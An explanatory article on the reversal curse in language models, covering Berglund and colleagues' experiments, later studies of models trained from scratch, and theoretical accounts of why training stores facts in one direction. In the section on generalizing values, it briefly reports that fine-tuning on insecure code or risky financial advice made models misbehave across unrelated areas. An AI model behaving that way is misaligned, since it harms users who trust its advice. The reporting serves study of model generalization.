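# The reversal curse and the limits of generalization from facts in language models

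## How a language model learns and answers from facts

The reversal curse is a failure of generalization in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model trained on the sentence "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly answered "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" with Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not name Tom Cruise when asked "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Across about 1,500 pairs of celebrities and parents, it was much better at naming the parent than the child.

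Anyone who understands the first fact can answer both questions. The failure therefore raises the question of whether training on a sentence generally teaches a model its meaning or only its wording. A model that had learned the meaning, a relation between two people, should be able to start from either of them. If it had learned only the wording, it would tend to continue "Tom Cruise's mother is" with a certain name, which would not help when the prompt began with the mother. A model could also fall between these extremes, and where it falls may depend on its size, how often the fact appeared in its training text, and whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

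The shorthand "A is B" can mislead. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, a valid reversal swaps the two names and replaces the relation with its inverse. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise"; swapping only the names would make Cruise the mother. A model that doesn't swap only the names has made no mistake, so the answer to the reverse question must follow from the training sentence. For a similar reason, Berglund and colleagues used descriptions meant to fit only one person, since nobody who had learned "A is a composer" could identify A from the word "composer".

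### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. An autoregressive model, the type behind most chatbots, predicts each token from the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the probability that the model assigns to the whole is a product:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

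Here P(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. Training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of this product over a very large collection of text. Each factor is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. The sentence about Cruise therefore trains the model to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", but it has no factor for producing "Tom Cruise" after a mention of his mother.

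To write an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The program running the model then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The choice of token depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random, so the same question can get different answers.

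A network of simple processing units arranged in layers computes the probabilities. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and large models have billions of weights. The tokens enter as numbers and pass through the layers in turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that each layer transforms them into more abstract features. In a network for images, for example, early layers may respond to edges, which later layers combine into faces. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which an attention mechanism lets the model draw on the relevant parts of the earlier text at each token. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields the prediction for one token.

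During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The model learns facts only through these adjustments, so whatever it retains about Tom Cruise's family consists of many small changes to weights it also uses for everything else it has learned.

Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage, pre-training, runs over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months and produces a base model with a broad stock of information. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller set of texts. It can use examples for the model to imitate, or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. Developers use these methods to turn a base model into an assistant with a certain manner and, they hope, certain values. Researchers also use fine-tuning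 to teach a model a handful of new facts and then test what it can do with them.

### Information in the prompt and information in the weights

A model can answer using both information in its prompt and information stored in its weights during training. The prompt is the text the model is given, plus whatever it has written so far. Researchers say that a model uses information *in context* when the information is in the prompt, and *out of context* when it comes from training alone.

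A language model has far more storage for each token of its prompt than for each token of its training text. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that knowledge in the weights is a "hazy recollection" of the training text, and compared the prompt to working memory. Patel illustrated the difference with Meta's Llama 3. Its 70-billion-weight version trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for roughly 0.07 bits per training token. For each token of a prompt, the same kind of model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy said a model answers a question about a book much better with the full chapter in the prompt than from its recollection of having trained on it.

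Haziness alone does not explain the reversal curse. GPT-4 could readily name Cruise's mother, an obscure detail, but only when asked in one direction. Models can also easily reverse facts given in the prompt, even though they fail to reverse facts stored in their weights. Berglund and colleagues showed four sizes of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, three worked examples and then asked them to restate invented statements from the prompt in the other order. The three larger models succeeded every time. The smallest, with 350 million weights, was perfect in one direction and scored 96.67 percent in the other.

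### How researchers score trained knowledge

Real facts are a poor test of what a model learned from a particular sentence. Researchers outside the company that built a model rarely know what text it was trained on, and a well-known fact will have appeared in that text many times, in many phrasings and often in both orders. If a model names the first woman in space when asked, it may have been trained on a document that put the description before the name. Berglund and colleagues therefore treated their results on celebrities as tentative.

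Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". No such director exists, so the model can't have learned about her from other text, and the researchers control every sentence that mentions her, including the order of name and description. They fine-tune the model on these synthetic facts and then test it with prompts that are not in the training set, so it can't answer just by copying a training sentence word for word. The results may not carry over to natural facts, the real ones a model learned in its original training, because those appeared inside long and varied documents, while the synthetic facts are a few thousand short sentences about nonexistent people.

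The simplest score is exact-match accuracy. The model answers at temperature zero, and its answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the expected string. In Berglund and colleagues' main experiment, each set had 30 facts, so a model that named one of the 30 people at random would be right 3.3 percent of the time. Exact match works better for names than for long answers, because a correct description scores zero if it is worded differently.

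Exact match is also a coarse measure. Suppose that training on "A is B" raised the probability of A as an answer to B from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model would still give some other answer every time, and exact match would not detect the change. Researchers therefore also compare the log-probability of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, with that of a wrong answer of the same kind. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean more probable answers; with natural logarithms, −10 stands for about one in 22,000. In one run of the largest GPT-3 model, the correct name averaged −10.47 after its description and a randomly chosen wrong name averaged −10.28. If the model had formed any association from description to name, the correct name's average should have been reliably higher. To test for a reliable difference,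 Berglund and colleagues averaged over ten prompts for each fact and applied a paired t-test, which estimates how easily chance could produce a difference of the observed size.

Even this comparison measures a model's output rather than its beliefs. Berglund and colleagues note that a language model is trained to predict what people write, so it could in principle infer "B is A" from "A is B" without showing it. They argue that the inference should still affect its predictions. People who write "A is B" often write "B is A" too, in the same document or another, so a good predictor of human text would raise the probability of "B is A" after encountering "A is B".

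*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) provides a finer set of measures for natural facts in recent models. It takes facts from Wikipedia and classifies questions about them by the order in which the source text mentions the entities. The answer to a direct question is the entity mentioned second, and the answer to a reverse question is the one mentioned first. In the paper's example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band played its first gig there.

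They then separated three things that a single accuracy figure runs together:

- *Encoding.* The model gets the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and has to complete it, or to answer a question placed at the end of the passage. Success on either task counts as evidence that the fact is somewhere in the weights.
- *Recall.* The model gets a question without the passage. To count as knowing a fact, it must pass all four questions about it, two direct and two reverse, in different phrasings.
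- *Recognition.* The model picks the answer from four options.

Scoring such answers by exact match would reject too many good ones, so Calderon and colleagues had each model answer every question eight times, at a temperature of 1, and used a second model to grade the answers. With c answers graded correct and i graded incorrect, the question's grade is c / (c + i), and the model passes if the grade exceeds one half. Answers that the grader can't label as correct or incorrect are not counted. For example, five correct answers, two incorrect ones and one that is too vague give 5/7, or 0.71, which is a pass. The choice of rule matters when comparing studies. Berglund and colleagues used a far more lenient rule than a majority for the reverse questions about celebrities. They asked GPT-4 each question ten times and accepted a single correct answer, partly because the model might name another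 of the parent's children.

The definition of encoding is open to some doubt, because a model might guess the missing item from the many hints in a hundred-word passage. Calderon and colleagues tried to select items that nobody could guess from the passage. They also didn't let the model write out its reasoning during the encoding tasks, since it could have derived an answer that its weights did not hold.

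### Out-of-context reasoning

Answering a reverse question takes a small inference from something learned in training. Owain Evans, who managed the reversal-curse project, uses the general term "out-of-context reasoning" for such inferences. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the prompt or in the text the model has written so far.

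His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. This is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. The year is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts. If the model answers correctly, it has presumably combined the facts inside the network, a process researchers call latent reasoning.

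The same model may instead write that Swift was born in 1989, that Cela won the literature prize in 1989, and that the answer is therefore Cela. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Once the model has written "1989", the year is part of the context, and the second step becomes an ordinary question about who won the prize that year. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning systems, to produce such steps routinely. A test of latent reasoning has to prevent the model from writing these steps before it answers.

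A correct immediate answer does not prove that the model reasoned, because a training document might already combine the same facts. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure, so they look for pairs that are unlikely to have appeared together in print, which is probably true of Swift and Cela.

Out-of-context reasoning can also affect how a model behaves. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trace the idea to an earlier experiment by Berglund's group. The researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot named Pangolin that speaks German, and the model then replied in German when prompted as Pangolin. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define the term differently from Evans, as deducing implications by associating concepts, including those with no causal link. On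 their account, the same mechanism produces both sound inferences and falsehoods, so a model that goes beyond its training sentences does not necessarily understand them.

### The claim that larger models generalize by meaning

The reversal curse contrasts with a more optimistic claim, that models rely less on wording and more on meaning as they grow. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made a form of this claim in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They estimated which training texts had most affected a model's outputs and found larger models "typically generalizing at a more abstract level". Full meaning-level generalization is applying what a model learned in training wherever its meaning applies, regardless of wording, order or setting.

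One version of the claim, about knowledge, is that a large enough model can use a fact in any form after learning it from one sentence. The easiest test is a paraphrase that keeps the original order. A reverse question is harder, and a two-hop question tests a different ability, which is combining the fact with another from a separate document. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so success with paraphrases is weak evidence for this version. If this version is right, larger models should answer reverse and two-hop questions more accurately, even when they write no intermediate steps and the training text gave the facts in only one order.

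The other version concerns values. Developers can train a model on only so many situations, and they want the honesty or restraint it learns there to carry over to situations nobody foresaw. According to this version, a large model learns the underlying value from the examples, not just the particular responses. The effects of fine-tuning sometimes spread this way, though not always as developers want. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes experiments in which training on insecure computer code or risky financial advice made models misbehave across many unrelated areas. In another experiment, training a model to give 19th-century bird names led it to act in general as though it were living in that century.

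Evidence for the version about facts does not automatically support the version about values, or vice versa. A fact such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother links two specific items, and a test can check it against a single right answer. A value is a tendency that has to hold across many situations, and most values have no obvious reverse. A model might therefore fail to reverse a sentence about a composer but still apply the caution it learned on medical questions to legal ones. It might also answer every reversed question correctly but apply its trained honesty only in conversations that resemble the training examples.

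## The experiments that found the reversal curse

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, two members of Berglund's group, noticed the reversal curse during the project that produced the German-speaking chatbot Pangolin. Models in that project had combined facts from separate training documents, and the group wanted to know which inferences models fail to draw from their training text. Berglund and colleagues then tested reversal in three experiments. In two of them, they fine-tuned models on invented material, and in the other they asked existing models about real celebrities and their parents.

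### Invented celebrities

GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions for the first experiment, and the researchers randomly divided the facts into three sets of 30. In one set, every sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers did not test the model on this set, but included it so that the model could learn that facts often appear in both orders and perhaps apply the pattern to the other 60 facts.

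Each fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order in which it was presented, because the group had found in an earlier project that paraphrases help a model generalize from a fact. A paraphrase might add that Barrington was famous or that her film was a masterpiece, but never changed the order of name and description. The training set had 3,600 short documents, none of which mentioned more than one celebrity.

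After fine-tuning on these documents, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer to the following percentages of new prompts:

| Order in the training sentences | Direct prompts | Reverse prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 percent partly reflects how strict exact match is with descriptions. The reverse scores are below the 3.3 percent expected from random guessing.

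Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of the right name and a random wrong one, and found no sign of a weaker association. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and none of the twelve runs had a statistically significant difference. The smallest p-value on the t-test (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large) was 0.07. The wrong name had the higher average log-probability in eleven of the twelve runs, including the one with the smallest p-value, so there was no hint of a small reverse effect that a larger sample might have confirmed.

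When the sentence was in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 model could almost always reverse it. The models could make the inference, but they did not make it from sentences they had seen only in training.

### Attempts to make reversal work

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result of this kind is hard to establish, because a setup they did not try might have worked. Model size made no difference, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Changing the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and batch size (how many examples go into a step) during fine-tuning made no difference either. They tried 20 combinations of these settings on the smallest GPT-3 and another 12 on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-1, an early model family from Meta. The paraphrases and the 30 facts in both orders were meant to help but did not.

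Training on a larger dataset did not help the smallest GPT-3 answer reverse prompts. The dataset had 100 facts per set, 100 paraphrases of each fact and 40,000 documents in all. The model named the right person in 99.9 percent of direct prompts for the description-first facts, but scored only 9.8 percent on direct prompts for the name-first facts. The researchers suggest that the second score was low because the greater variety of wordings made exact matches rarer. The model scored 0.0 percent on reverse prompts for both kinds of fact. The researchers ran this version of the experiment only once.

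The researchers also tried prompt tuning, which adjusts a few strings of numbers placed before the prompt without changing the model's weights. They trained Llama-1 this way on 30 variations of the sentence about Barrington. The model then predicted her name no better after her own description than after descriptions from other training examples.

The third experiment replaced facts with instructions. It used 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One version of the training set phrased the instructions as "Answer [question] with [answer]", and another phrased them as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training set also contained the question followed by its answer, to show how to follow the instruction. The test used the other 100 questions.

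Three sizes of Llama-1 answered more than 80 percent of these questions correctly when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7 percent when it had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably chance, because many of the answers suit several questions and a model that repeats answers from its training will sometimes give the right one. This result is harder to explain away than the one about celebrities, because the training set included a thousand demonstrations of what a reversed instruction requires. However, a model could fit those demonstrations by memorizing each one, without using the instructions.

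### The meaning of "is"

Several early readers doubted that the models had made a mistake, because "is" often does not mean "equals". One commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log pointed out that "Socrates is a man" does not make "man" another word for Socrates, and argued that a model is right not to reverse such sentences. A reply to Berglund, Tong and colleagues' post *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* on the forum LessWrong made the same point with "the apple is red".

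Even the leading example in the first version of the paper, "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", has this problem. Another commenter on Language Log pointed out that the ninth chancellor was Friedrich Ebert if the count starts with German unification in 1871. The published version uses Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space, instead.

The objection applies less to the experiments than to the slogan. "Uriah Hawthorne is *the* composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" makes clear which kind of "is" it contains, as a third commenter on the blog replied, and a model that reasons should be able to tell such sentences from the one about Socrates. The instructions in the third experiment do not depend on "is" at all.

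In the discussion on LessWrong, Berglund and colleagues also replied with evidence from the log-probabilities. A model that was unsure whether a sentence could be reversed should still have made the right name somewhat more probable, but they found no increase. They added that even a sentence that can't be reversed carries information in both directions. "A mothered B" doesn't imply that B mothered A, but it makes sentences such as "B knows A" more likely. Some association from B back to A would therefore be useful whatever the relation between them.

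Critics had better grounds for attacking one phrase in the original abstract, which accused the models of "a basic failure of logical deduction". The abstract of the published version drops the phrase and keeps the other half of the charge, that models do not generalize a common pattern in their training data. Berglund and colleagues call this a failure of meta-learning, by which they mean that the model has not learned from its data how one kind of sentence bears on another. Suppose that a collection of text contains the sentence "n is d", for some name n and description d. Let n′ and d′ be a name and a description from the same collection, paired at random. Their claim is that

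P("d is n") > P("d′ is n′")

where P is the probability of finding the sentence in such text. A model could learn this regularity by counting, with no grasp of logic or identity, and a model that had learned it would pass the log-probability test. This version of the charge survives the objection about "is", but it depends on a premise that the paper calls intuitive and does not measure.

One reply to Berglund and colleagues' post argued that if a model meets a claim many times in one order and never in the other, the missing order is itself evidence that people do not write it. Another commenter imagined 20,000 people all saying "A is B" and none saying "B is A". A model that imitated them well might learn that B is A but avoid saying so. The 30 facts that appeared in both orders are some evidence against this explanation, because they made reversed sentences a normal part of the training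 text. But the same text also contained twice as many facts that never appeared in reverse.

### Real celebrities and their parents

In the remaining experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested for the same effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. It answered correctly at least once in ten tries for 33 percent of the pairs. A chart caption in the same paper gives 28 percent without explaining the difference. The caption reports GPT-3.5's average over ten tries, a stricter measure, so GPT-4's lower figure may come from a similar calculation.

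The 79 and 33 percent figures understate the gap because they have different bases. The 79 percent is a share of all the parents the researchers asked about, while the 33 percent is a share of only the parents GPT-4 had already named. On those 1,573 pairs, GPT-4 scored 100 percent when asked for the parent, because the pairs it got wrong were excluded, and 33 percent when asked for the child.

Berglund and colleagues nevertheless call this evidence tentative, because they could not show that the facts GPT-4 failed to reverse had appeared in only one order in its training text. They hypothesize that writers mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer when writing about Tom Cruise, but seldom write about her and mention him. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, in which case some of its failures would be refusals. To check this, the researchers tested base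 models from the Llama-1 family, which had no such fine-tuning. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

A reply to Berglund and colleagues' post raised another difficulty, which the Llama test does not address. "Tom Cruise" refers to one very famous man, while "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could be any of several women, none of them famous in her own right. Nearly every question in the harder direction starts from an obscure name, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of order and fame. The experiment with invented celebrities avoids this problem because no one in it was famous. Cruise was also an unlucky example because his mother appears in print under more than one name, and the group conceded in the discussion that it should have highlighted another pair.

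A commenter in the same discussion found that GPT-4 could usually name Cruise as Pfeiffer's son when instructed to list famous celebrities and their mothers if it did not know the answer. Once GPT-4 has written the pair in the familiar order, the fact is in its context, where the model can easily reverse it. The information was already in the weights, but the mother's name alone was not enough to retrieve it.

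People also disagreed about whether the gap matters in practice. One commenter argued that hardly anyone asks who Pfeiffer's son is, and that if people began to ask, the answer would soon appear in training text in the order they needed. A member of the group agreed that facts many people care about tend to appear in both orders, but replied that a model doing new scientific work may need facts that are recent or that few people have thought worth writing about, and those may appear in only one order.

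### Models trained from scratch

The experiments with invented material also had a weakness, because they taught the facts by fine-tuning. A commenter on Berglund and colleagues' post argued that GPT-3 had already learned in pre-training that "Daphne Barrington" is nobody in particular, and that a few thousand sentences then had to overcome this. The commenter predicted that a strong model trained on the same facts in pre-training would depend less on their order, and perhaps not at all. Berglund and colleagues, who had used fine-tuning to save money, expected no such difference. Influence-function estimates by Grosse and colleagues supported their view, suggesting that order matters in pre-training too.

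Allen-Zhu and Li had already run the missing experiment, which they published in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) within days of the other paper. They trained models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, so no earlier training could interfere. Each biography gives, in six sentences, a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A typical biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". In the basic versions, the name always comes before the facts.

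The researchers then split the people into two halves. For one half, they trained the models on reverse questions and their answers, such as a question asking for the name of the person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. They then tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half, for whom the models had seen only biographies. Some of these questions have no unique answer, since 100,000 people share 67,200 possible birth dates. The easiest version removed this ambiguity by giving all six facts about a person, and it asked only for the first name. The models still scored close to zero.

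This design counters the suggestion that a model may have learned the reverse fact but not output it. The training data included reverse questions with correct answers for tens of thousands of people. Such questions were therefore a normal part of the text the model was trained to imitate, and it should have given the name if it had learned the reverse fact.

Neither the training schedule nor the wording changed the result. Allen-Zhu and Li tried adding the questions after the biographies and mixing the two from the start. They also tried 16 versions of the biographies, some with five differently worded entries per person and the sentences in random order. This variety did not help with reverse questions, which ask for the person's name, although it greatly helps with direct questions, which supply the name. In their companion study, a model trained on one fixed biography per person, and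 then on sample questions about some of the people, answered only 9.7 percent of direct questions about the rest. Using five reworded and shuffled biographies per person raised this to more than 96.6 percent.

Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that the name first appeared in the second sentence, in the third or at the end, after the facts that the question would give. The models could then use those facts to produce the name. Allen-Zhu and Li note that such a question is no longer a reverse question, because the training text also puts the facts before the name. The result still shows that the models could store a link from facts to names.

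In the LessWrong discussion, Berglund and colleagues said that the reversal curse does not apply to text of the form "A is B. A is also C", because the second A comes after B and so the text contains both orders. One version of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies had this form, with the full name at the start of all six shuffled sentences, but models trained on it still failed reverse questions. A likely reason is that the model can copy the name from earlier in the same text, so it gets no practice in recalling the name from the facts. To prevent the reversal curse, the facts seem to need to come before the *first* mention of the name.

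Allen-Zhu and Li got the same result when they repeated the test with as many as 5 million people and with three model designs, at up to about 5.5 times the size of their main model. They conclude that language models cannot do this kind of search regardless of size. The largest model they trained had fewer than a billion weights, which is too small to support so broad a claim. Berglund and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion weights, but only by fine-tuning it. Neither group trained a model of that size from scratch on facts whose order it controlled.

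To extend the claim to large models, Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on texts it had probably trained on many times. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent of the time. This gap is weak evidence about facts, because a sentence in a novel does not imply the one before it, and few people could pass the test either. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added tasks with Chinese idioms and poems that they thought many high-school graduates in China would find simple, and GPT-4 had great difficulty with those too. They present all these results as illustrations because they could not inspect GPT-4's training text.

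GPT-4 did better with the Bible, where it could find the verse before a given one by writing out the steps. It wrote the number of the given verse, such as 9:5, subtracted one, and recited verse 9:4. The numbers helped because they appear both before and after the verses in online text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents for the same reason.

### Recall in people

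Berglund and colleagues assume that a person who learns that Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Some readers of their post were less sure that people differ so much from models. One predicted that people, like the models, would find it easier to name a celebrity's parent than to name the celebrity when given the parent, because they file the information under the celebrity. Another expected the opposite, because many people would recognize the mother's name in a question but could not produce it as an answer. A fair test would put the two questions to separate groups, since anyone who has just answered one can easily answer the other. Nobody in the discussion reported results from such a test.

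Psychologists have studied a related effect for decades: people recall things less well in backward order than in forward order. Berglund and colleagues cite five studies of this effect, published between 1995 and 2019. In one, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, and argued that the two depend on different mechanisms. Berglund and colleagues also cite work on primates, which often fail to apply what they have learned in one temporal order to the reverse order.

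Backward recall in humans only loosely resembles the reversal curse. Reciting the alphabet or a list of digits backwards means reproducing a whole sequence in an unfamiliar order, whereas a reverse question gives one half of a pair and asks for the other. The effect is also smaller in humans. People find backward recall harder, but the fine-tuned models had no measurable ability to answer in reverse, and Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect so stark in humans.

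A member of the group offered a guess on LessWrong about why people and models might differ. People may also learn in one direction, but when they memorize a pair they tend to rehearse it in both, as a student of Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". A model trained on one sentence gets only the order in that sentence. The member called the idea highly speculative, and none of the group's experiments tested it.

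## Why training stores a fact in one direction

The smallest model that shows the reversal curse is a table of scores. Suppose that a language has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and that a model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Its weights are sixteen scores, written W[current token, next token], and all of them start at zero. The model turns the scores in a row into probabilities with the softmax function, which real language models also use:

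P(j | i) = exp(W[i, j]) / Σₖ exp(W[i, k])

Here i is the current token, j is a possible next token, and the sum runs over all four tokens. While every score is zero, each token has a probability of 0.25 after any other.

Now train the model on the text "A then B", meaning token A followed directly by token B. The loss is −log P(B | A), which shrinks as B becomes more probable after A. Training moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. With softmax, the gradient for each score in row A is the predicted probability minus the target:

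∂loss / ∂W[A, j] = P(j | A) − target(j)

The target is 1 for B, the token that came next, and 0 for the others. The gradient is therefore 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for W[A, B] and 0.25 for the rest of the row. A step of size 1 subtracts these values:

| Current token | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
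| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step raises the probability of B after A from 0.25 to about 0.48. A second step raises it to about 0.65, and more steps bring it close to 1. Row B never changes because the training text contains no prediction made from B, so the probability of A after B stays at 0.25 however long training lasts.

Training on other pairs in both directions doesn't help either. If the text also contained "C then D" and "D then C", those sentences would change rows C and D but not row B, so the table can't learn that pairs are reversible in general.

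A transformer might avoid this problem because it has no separate weight for each pair of tokens. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes its scores with weights that all tokens share. A training step that makes B more likely after A therefore also changes the scores of other pairs, including the score of A after B. With enough examples of reversible pairs, training might shape the shared weights so that a model that learns a fact in one order also learns it in the other.

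### How little the shared weights help

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out how much of a training step reaches the reverse direction in two simplified models. In the simpler one, called a bilinear model, the score of B after A is

score(B | A) = aᵀ Θ b

where a and b are the embeddings of A and B, each d numbers long, and Θ is a d × d matrix of weights that all pairs share. The gradient again depends on the target minus the prediction. A step of size η on "A then B" adds η · a(b − m)ᵀ to Θ, where m is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. The score of A after B therefore changes by

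η · (b · a) · ((b − m) · a)

The dot product b · a measures how closely the embeddings of A and B point in the same direction. If the embeddings are unrelated, the product is close to zero, so the training step barely changes the reverse score.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the embeddings are random and fixed during training. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers and a length of about 1, the dot product of two different embeddings is typically around 0.03. The first training step then changes the reverse score roughly a thousandth as much as the forward score. In the extreme case, each embedding is all zeros except for a 1 in its own position. The dot product of any two different embeddings is then zero, and Θ becomes the table of scores.

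Their theorem covers the whole of training, not just one step. The model trains on many pairs in both orders and on one further pair in a single order, and the test is the missing order of that pair. If the embeddings are long enough and the initial weights are small, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the missing order, t is the time spent training, and ε is a number that can be as small as one likes if the embeddings are long enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value would leave the reverse loss at 93 percent of its own starting value or more. The result also holds for a model that starts from pre-trained weights and can already reverse older pairs, as long as the new pairs begin near chance. The theorem requires embeddings whose length grows as a power of the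 vocabulary size, but in their experiments the length needed to grow only with its logarithm.

Their other model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for the trained order but never exceeds 1/M for the missing order, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The proof of this result is less informative about shared weights than the bilinear one, because it starts the score matrix at zero and treats every entry as a weight that training can change independently. The matrix is therefore a larger version of the four-token table. The proof also extends to chains of two facts learned separately.

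Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, removed this simplification by building the score matrix as the product of two trained matrices, so no entry can change alone. Gradient descent still left all the candidate names tied on a reverse question. Their proof does assume that attention is fixed and that the embedding of the inverse relation is the exact negative of the original relation's embedding. Adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text broke the tie in the same model. The architecture could therefore represent the reverse fact, but training on forward sentences alone did not produce weights that represented it.

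To test whether the theory holds for deeper networks, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model of the GPT-2 design from scratch on 200 invented pairs, with one token for each entity. The training text gave 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes through the text, the model's results, averaged over ten runs, were almost perfect on the training sentences but no better than random guessing on the missing orders. They also measured the score the model gave each token when its partner was the only input. These scores were large in the trained direction and near zero in the other, as the theory predicts. Still, 140 examples may be too few for the model to learn a general rule of reversal.

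### One entity, two representations

Ordinary transformers can learn to reverse facts from thousands of examples if they don't have to read names. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) invented facts using six pairs of inverse relations, such as "wife" and "husband". The training data gave every fact about one group of entities in both directions. It gave each fact about a separate group in only one direction, chosen at random, and the researchers tested the model on the other direction. Each entity had its own embedding, so the model received Tom Smith as a single item instead of the words of his name, and it chose its answer from a list of such items.

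The researchers scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the model ranks the right entity first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the final score is the average. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, with 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the group that appeared in both directions. These figures slightly overstate performance, because each is a model's best score on the test questions at any point in training.

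This success does not contradict Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which assumes fixed embeddings that are very long relative to the vocabulary. Wang and Sun's embeddings changed during training and had only 768 numbers each for thousands of entities. The success is harder to reconcile with the failure of the 24-layer model, which also had one token per entity. An obvious possible explanation is that model's much smaller number of examples, but the training settings also differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

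Wang and Sun then gave the entities names. Each name was a unique pair of tokens, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. With 50,000 entities appearing in both directions, standard transformers answered 0.0 percent of the reverse questions correctly. Changing their depth or using the same embeddings for input and output made no difference. A shortage of examples cannot explain the failure, because models succeeded with the same number when the entities had no names. The difficulty seems to lie in mapping names to entities and back.

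Wang and Sun connect this difficulty to the binding problem in neuroscience, the question of how a brain combines information from different places into a single perception or idea. They propose two causes, inconsistency and entanglement.

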